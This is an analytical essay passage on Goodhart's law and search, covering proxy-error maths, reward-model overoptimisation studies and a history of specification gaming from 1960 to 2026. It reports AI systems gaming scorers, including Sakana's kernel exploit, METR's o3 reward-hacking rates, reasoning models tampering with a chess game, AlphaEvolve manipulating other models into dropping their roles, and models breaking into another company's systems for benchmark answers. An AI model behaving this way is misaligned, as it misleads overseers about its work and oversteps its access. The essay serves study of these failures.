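Distance from familiar behaviour would matter much less if the score were always right. Suppose a search ranks answers by a proxy U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is an error, and the two are independent and each follow the standard normal curve. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 1,000 answers has an expected proxy score of 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. Since value and error vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average, and the expected true value of the chosen answer is 2.29. In general, when the proxy rises by one point, true value rises by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) points on average.

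The search achieves a lower true value than the proxy score indicated, and lower than the 3.24 it would have achieved with an exact score. The result is still good, and true value keeps rising as n increases.

This shortfall is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The causal and adversarial forms require somebody to intervene in the system or game the measure. The regressional and extremal forms need only selection, so only these two are relevant to premise 3.

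In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, as in the example above. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it is apparently the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a noisy score. These claims can both be true. In the example, Bayes' rule would halve every score, which makes the forecast accurate but leaves the same answer ranked first. The correction changes the choice only if some candidates have noisier scores than others.

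Normal errors are a favourable assumption, because very large ones almost never occur. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Suppose the chance that the error X exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1, and V is as before. Half the time, the largest of a thousand such errors is above 38, while the best true value among a thousand answers is about 3. The winner is therefore nearly always the answer with the largest error. Since the error is unrelated to value, the winner's true value is about 0 on average.

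| Samples (n) | True value, exact score | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | about 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | about 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | about 0.003 |

When a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, selecting a little on the proxy score raises true value, but selecting much harder undoes the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They keep only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds some threshold, and then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the remaining outputs falls back to the average before selection. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application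 to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse case than losing the gain. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top proxy scores.

If the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can also have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, as Kwa and colleagues prove. In the example, suppose one in ten thousand of a policy's answers is overrated by at least a million. Errors above a million average two million under this curve, so the policy's average score is about 200 higher than the reference policy's, yet the divergence is only about 0.002 nats. A small divergence therefore does not rule out extreme behaviour, which matters for methods that limit search by penalising divergence.

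To find out whether real scoring models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests and ambiguous in one. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best example they found in one answer out of a hundred would diverge from its reference model by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average score. These results suggest that the tails are light, but the guarantee for light tails also assumes that error is independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate that assumption.

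Even a little dependence can cause problems. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems whose answers are either right or wrong, with normally distributed scores for each group, so neither group has a heavy tail. If right answers score higher on average by D, but the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation larger by s, best-of-n sampling improves at first and then gets worse as n grows, because the highest scores belong to wrong answers. The best wrong answer scores as high as the best right one at roughly n = exp(D²/(2s²)). If D = 1, this takes about 3,000 samples when s = 0.25 and about 7 when s = 0.5.

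Extremal Goodhart is the case where selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a scoring model may keep scoring longer answers higher, even when they are far longer than any reader wants. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen because the proxy rests on a simplified relationship that was accurate enough only in the observed range, or because the relationship itself changes outside that range. Their example of the second is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, so the same reading now goes with worse damage. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and judges the extremal form harder to anticipate because behaviour changes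 sharply as a system scales up.

A scoring model learns from ordinary answers, so its scores are less reliable for the unusual ones that a large search finds. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that best-of-n sampling can fail because, with enough samples, it turns up atypical responses that the scoring model's training covered poorly.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

The noise model assumes that random error affects each candidate. Another argument concerns variables that the objective omits. In an online comment, *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the solution.

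When a variable that the objective ignores goes to an extreme, it is usually because the variable competes with something the objective counts. The planner's objective gives no weight to the café customers' comfort, but it does count time, and leaving them in peace would take five more minutes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. The world has L attributes, and people want more of every one. A shared constraint limits what is feasible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

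The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Users' utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each. Its objective counts only revenue and engagement.

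| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves matters, because revenue and engagement were too low. A designer who watched only this stage would conclude that the objective worked. After that, the objective keeps rising, but the losses elsewhere outweigh the gains.

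Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its minimum there. Their main theorem identifies when this outcome becomes arbitrarily bad, meaning that optimising the objective ends below any given level of utility if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while people remain as well off as before.

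The assumptions are strong. Attributes have to compete through a single constraint, and the robot has to push its objective all the way to the best feasible value. An omitted variable that competes with nothing may not change at all, which is consistent with Russell's "often". For example, the planner has no reason to change the colour of the car. The result also describes the end point of optimisation, but real systems stop earlier, possibly while they are still doing good.

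### Measurements on language models

To find where further optimisation stops improving a real system's outputs, researchers need to know the true value of each output, but human judgements are too expensive to collect by the million. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

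The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the results for best-of-n sampling fitted the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted an experiment that went up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, the whole gain has gone at four times the divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 19 samples (2 nats), for instance, best-of-8,100 (8 nats) would be no better than a single answer.

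Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise cannot explain a fall in true value, because true value would then keep rising. They interpret α as reflecting the regressional form of Goodhart's law and attribute most of β, and therefore the decline, to the extremal form. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Increasing the answering model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

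Gao and colleagues also optimised with reinforcement learning and found a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar. They warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

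The rise and fall is common, but it isn't the only possibility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied a class of methods that includes best-of-n sampling, in which stronger optimisation shifts the choice steadily towards higher proxy scores. Their theorem states that the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This allows four curves:

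- True reward rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls from the start.

The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although only one of its four curves rises and then falls. Its claim that the curve turns at most once also seems too broad, since it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose that an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 60th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.35 for a single answer, 0.70 for the best of 5, 0.10 for the best of 100 and 0.99 for the best of 5,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that true reward turns at most once as the proxy score increases. The curve up to the largest n tested is therefore weak evidence about what happens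 at larger n.

Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy agree perfectly with the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. True reward rose and then fell as the number of samples, n, increased. When the disagreement was confined to the top 5 per cent, a less greedy version of the search earned about 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-n from around 50 samples on. Somebody who checked responses at random would find the proxy right 19 times out of 20, because a single response has only a 5 per cent chance of landing in the bad region. But the best of 10 lands there 40 per cent of the time and the best of 50 does so 92 per cent of the time, so the fall in true reward is unsurprising.

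The second experiment used proxies whose errors came from training. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward. The proxies were much smaller models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Each proxy then ranked 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward again rose and then fell. In others, the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, and the unmodified model did best.

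More preference data allows more search before the gold score peaks, but the returns are small. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 8,192 samples per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score achievable with a proxy grew roughly as the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, the 500-fold increase in data would raise it by about 40 per cent. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain scales with √min(log M, K), where K measures distance from the reference policy. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the reference policy adds no true value and may reduce it.

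In all these experiments, the gold model is itself a stand-in for people, so the experiments don't measure any gap between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When the score is exact

Every loss described above comes from a gap between the score and the intention that also affects the ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n sampling never makes things worse.

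A proof checker is a program that verifies whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Suppose that a search through a billion candidates finds a proof that passes the checker but that no mathematician would have written, because it uses a method nobody had tried. The proof is improbable under any human reference policy and may be new in kind. If the checker is correct, this extreme solution is still a good one, because it is a valid proof, and a longer search can only find more of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise concede that better optimisation produces more value for people if the objective completely represents what they want.

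So premise 3 alone is no reason for alarm. How worrying it is depends on how exact the score is at the extremes, including whether it measures the right thing. A proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what the mathematician intended or whether anyone will learn from the proof. The route planner's score was exact in the same narrow way, since it correctly gave the lane's travel time as 6 minutes.

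## Unintended solutions found by search, from 1960 to 2026

In May 1960 *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He thought this belief made people complacent about losing control of what they built.

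The evidence came from game-playing programs. The simplest kind scored each legal move by a weighted sum of features, such as the pieces captured and the mobility of the remaining pieces, and played the move with the highest score. A learning program also stopped from time to time to look for the weights that best separated its wins from its losses, so it ran two searches, one over moves and one over ways of scoring them. Learning programs played only fair amateur chess, but after 10 to 20 hours of practice at checkers, they could beat their programmers.

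Wiener drew two warnings from this. The first was that if a machine acts much faster than people think, they may be able to understand in principle why it did something, but too late to intervene. The second was that a machine's instructions may differ from what people want. A bottle factory told to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because a real war would wipe out humanity before it supplied enough experience. If the rules for winning the game differed from what a country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points. In the terms of premise 4, the war game is both a proxy and a training distribution that cannot include a real nuclear war. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must first make certain that its purpose is "the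 purpose which we really desire". According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he had made much the same argument in a 1949 article that *The New York Times* requested but did not print at the time.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

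Samuel's claim is true, including in every case below, if "put in" means that a program's output follows from its code and data. If it means that the programmer foresaw the output, Samuel's own checkers program is a counterexample. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights nobody knew, and the search found the weights. It could easily beat novices but was far from mastering the game. It nevertheless left the false impression that checkers was a solved game, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*.

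Samuel's point about the will also does not apply to most of Wiener's examples. The bottle factory has no will of its own and does exactly what its owner specified. Samuel accepted that machines derive subsidiary intentions from the ones people give them, which is the step where Wiener expected trouble. But Wiener went further than those examples when he wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and that machines were coming closer to dominating people as they improved. The cases in this section do not test those claims, because the systems in them followed their instructions too literally.

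Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", while admitting that computers had developed far beyond anything Wiener expected. That judgement seems fair for the first twenty years. Since then, Wiener's warning about purpose has held up best. His warning about speed has been tested less, because in most of the cases below people could stop the search, look at the result and start again.

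### Three cases from digital evolution

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, such as programs or robot designs, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the researchers who ran such algorithms. Many describe specification gaming, which means scoring high in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score is a training reward, and many now also use that name for exploits in tests.

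GenProg searches for repairs to faulty programs and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of text files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

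No programmer would submit any of these as a repair, so they are far from the reference policy. They are also cruder than a real repair. An extreme policy does not have to be clever, and a search may reach a degenerate one first because it is simpler than doing the job. The only harm was some confusion and a few deleted files. After the researchers changed the tests or banned certain behaviour, GenProg found working repairs.

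In 1997 Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These solutions created a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator sometimes recorded no stress.

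Here the objective did include the variable that went to an extreme, but the simulator calculated it wrongly at values no designer had considered. This makes it a clear case of extremal Goodhart. The solution would have been disastrous in a real landing, but it did no damage in simulation and led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

The last case has no explicit score. Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. The system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

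Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

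The only loss was research time, but the case matters more for safety than the other two. The organisms had no knowledge of the test. It removed the fast copiers it could detect, so only undetected fast copiers remained. A developer who discards models until one passes a safety test, then deploys that one, applies the same kind of selection, although probably to far fewer candidates.

### The CoastRunners boat

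OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Training searched over steering policies, using the game's own score as the measure of success. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect a good race.

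The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Each turn was ordinary, but the whole policy was very unlike human play, because nearly all people try to finish the race. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game.

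This was not a failure of the search. DeepMind (2020) explained that the targets had changed the optimal policy, so a better algorithm would also have gone round in circles. Points for targets are a shaping reward, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based. To make them so, a designer gives every state s a value Φ(s) and rewards each move from s to s′ by the change in value:

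reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), ignoring any discount on later rewards.

These rewards add up to zero along any route that returns to its starting state. If the boat earned a point for each metre it advanced along the course and lost one for each metre it went back, it would earn nothing by circling in the lagoon. This removes the incentive to loop, but the designer still has to reward the right goal at the end.

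### Programs that language models write

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for fast GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. A language model proposed kernels, and evolutionary optimisation selected among them by speed, provided they passed a check for correct output. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not reproduce them. Sakana admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

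Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for such kernels, describes an exploit of this general kind. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluation code reads its "output" from memory that still holds an earlier result. Other exploits call a standard library instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel and never run it. Like GenProg's empty list, the do-nothing kernel is a simple trick that is far from anything intended. But the consequences this time went beyond lost laboratory time, because a company published figures that it then had to withdraw publicly.

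Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also uses a language model to revise programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several, but it also exploited flaws in the set-up, which the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon".

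The clearest example is the first problem they attempted. It asks for a function f that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x+t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

The numerator measures how much f overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, at the shift where the overlap is smallest. AlphaEvolve searched over functions, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, using values at a limited number of points. If a function changes sharply between those points, the estimate can be far from the true integral. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function whose score was impossibly high because of this error. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411, so any higher score had to be false.

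Georgiev and colleagues got no result on this problem. If they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, whose integrals a computer can compute exactly. That restriction worked on related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved every previous bound it attempted.

In two further experiments, the evolved programs could question a second, cheaper language model. In one, the programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and the second model had been given the answer and instructed not to reveal it. The best programs became efficient at tricking it into revealing the answer. The researchers then restricted it to answering yes or no.

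The other experiment was a logic puzzle with a prize of $110, in which cheap models played guards who lie or tell the truth by fixed rules. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Simpler wording raised this to $94. Later programs manipulated the guards into abandoning their roles, and eventually earned the full $110. This is less clearly a failure than the other cases because the manipulation made up for a defect in the guards, but it bypassed the logic the puzzle was supposed to require.

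A score can also leave out part of a task without anybody cheating. In a tiling problem, AlphaEvolve was told to find a method that worked on grids of every size n, but the evaluator tested only sizes where n was a perfect square. The resulting program was optimal for those sizes and inconsistent for others.

### How often language-model agents do this

Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models told to beat a strong chess engine often tampered with the game instead of playing it. Older language models usually did so only after being told that ordinary play would not work. The objective was simply to win, and the designers had assumed the models would pursue it with legal moves.

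*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports reward hacking by OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that newer ones have since surpassed. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, but may have missed some cases. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, which implies at least 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

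A single rate for a model is nearly meaningless when rates vary this much. METR suggests that o3 exploited RE-Bench tasks more often because it could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to consider bypassing it. Harder tasks or different software around the model may also explain the gap.

The quality of the tests also affects how often models reward hack. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, includes nine whose tests are arbitrary or contradict the problem statement. For instance, a test might require one particular answer when the statement allows many. A model that solves such a problem correctly will probably fail the tests, and can pass only by copying the expected answers into its program or changing the tests. Reward hacking was much more common on these problems, so a high rate on problems like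 these is partly due to the poor tests.

A low rate per run can also be misleading if someone then picks the highest-scoring run, as with the proxy that was wrong only about its top-scoring responses. If 0.7 per cent of attempts at a task exploit the scorer and outscore all the honest ones, the highest-scoring of a hundred unchecked attempts is an exploit about half the time. In practice exploits cluster on certain tasks, so the risk would be much higher on those tasks and close to zero on others.

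### What the anecdotes can support

Collections of anecdotes do not show how often search finds unintended solutions, because they do not count the total number of attempts. Lehman and colleagues advertised on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published what they call a "greatest hits" selection. They did not measure how often evolution surprises researchers, but they proposed a survey as future work. Georgiev and colleagues come closer to providing a rate, since they report on every problem they tried, but they do not count the problems on which AlphaEvolve cheated.

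Some of the missing numbers would count against the sceptic. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix an exploit and publish only the final, successful experiment. We also hear only about exploits that somebody noticed. Feldt became suspicious because the solutions came too early, and Ofria because copying rates rose when they should have been flat. Outsiders had to measure Sakana's kernels to find the exploit there. An exploit that produced a believable score at a believable time might have been published as a success. These cases show that search can return unintended solutions in many kinds of system, but not how often it does.

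These cases also lack a comparison group. To show that search is more dangerous than heuristics, we would need to know how often systems without search go wrong on the same tasks. Surprising solutions are also not necessarily harmful. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, researchers asked for the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk at every level of foot contact, including none. They assumed that walking with no feet on the ground was impossible, but the search met their request with an extreme gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

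Most of the exploits were harmless, and researchers usually patched them, but sometimes the search then found another. When Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump, he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. This improved the score nearly tenfold without a jump. In another project, physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms on a single point. After they corrected their model, the search found a solution that violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

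Patching works when people can inspect the result and rerun the search, and when mistakes do little harm. Those conditions held in nearly all the cases from digital evolution, but they do not always hold for agents with access to real computers. *Your AIs don't do what you want* describes how, in 2026, two OpenAI models under evaluation got a benchmark's answers by breaking into another company's live systems.

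A language model that games a test may be repeating something it has read, because people have written a great deal about loopholes, cheating and software exploits. In the logic puzzle, the notes that accompanied AlphaEvolve's programs included a proposal for the manipulation under its established name. This is evidence that selection favoured a known trick, but it does not show that the search went beyond its data. The risk to users may be the same either way, but the implications for premise 3 differ because the behaviour may not have been very improbable for the model to begin with.

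Algorithms that were not trained on text provide clearer evidence. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary method to maximise the score in the Atari game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without advancing to the second. The platforms began to blink and the score rose rapidly, taking the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play. The algorithm had no demonstrations to copy and no text about the game, so it must have found the bug by trying policies and keeping those that scored well.

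## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond what they were shown

Unlike the algorithm that played Q\*bert, a language model starts with a vast number of demonstrations. It first learns to predict the next word in text. The resulting model, called the base model, writes much as people do. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This is a search over policies, in which each update is meant to replace the current policy with one that scores higher.

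Reinforcement learning on language models tests premise 2, the claim that search stays competent on unfamiliar problems. It can reward only attempts that the model makes. If imitation had already made every successful attempt fairly likely, reinforcement learning would make the model more reliable but would not let it solve anything new. If reinforcement learning can find solutions that the base model would practically never write, search can go much further beyond what the model was shown.

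### Counting successes in k tries

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will usually fail at k = 1, but it has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. Pass@k with a large k therefore estimates how many problems the model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them.

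Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one on 30 per cent of tries and the other on 2 per cent. After training, the model solves the easier problem on 90 per cent of tries and never solves the harder one. Pass@1 has risen from 16 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

A model that scores zero on a problem may still be able to solve it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

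### Evidence that training stays within the base model's reach

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion. On every benchmark, the trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries steadily fell.

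A model can get a mathematics answer right by luck, so Yue and colleagues also checked the working. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark, they looked at 25 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its tries. For 24 of them, it had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. In a check of only two problems, the base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) did raise its whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale would do the same.

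Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted gains and losses question by question. Their main example is ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model deliberately trained for unusually long. They gave the starting model and the trained model the same number of tries, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the benchmark. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388 at least once and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 that the starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a gap this large. Losses outnumbered gains for all eight trained models in the study, though only narrowly for the larger ones.

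Reliability often improved greatly. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded on 96 per cent of single tries and the starting model on 12 per cent, but with 2,048 tries both solved every puzzle. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of tries tested.

The comparison probably understates the gains from reinforcement learning in ProRL. The starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained by reinforcement learning, so the "base" model probably already had some of what reinforcement learning had discovered.

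The same pattern still appeared in 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps of reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would be one problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of models doing arithmetic and found that training had changed the distribution of their outputs but not their internal representations of errors.

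Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning is limited in principle because it cannot strengthen an output that has no chance of occurring. This is true, but the limit rarely matters. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible string of words some probability above zero, including every proof anyone will ever write. The practical question is how improbable a solution can be before training fails to find it.

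Training can change behaviour a great deal even if it only reweights what the base model could already do. Suppose the base model finds a kind of solution once in 1,024 tries, and training makes the model use it every time. On that problem, the policy has moved at least log 1,024, or 6.9 nats, from the base model. If that solution is a reward hack, the trained model now routinely exploits a loophole that testers would almost never have seen the base model use. So the results of Yue and colleagues count against the long reach in premise 2 but weaken premise 3 much less.

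### Puzzles that the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a task that a model could not have learned from its training text. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new families of puzzles. In one family, HAS, the program must accept exactly the robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 tries at each.

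Ordinary reinforcement learning also got nowhere. The method that Sun and colleagues used, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems that would extend its abilities.

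Sun and colleagues got round this with staged rewards. For about 100 steps they gave partial credit, equal to the share of test cases that a program passed. Even then, fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test, and progress stalled. They then switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

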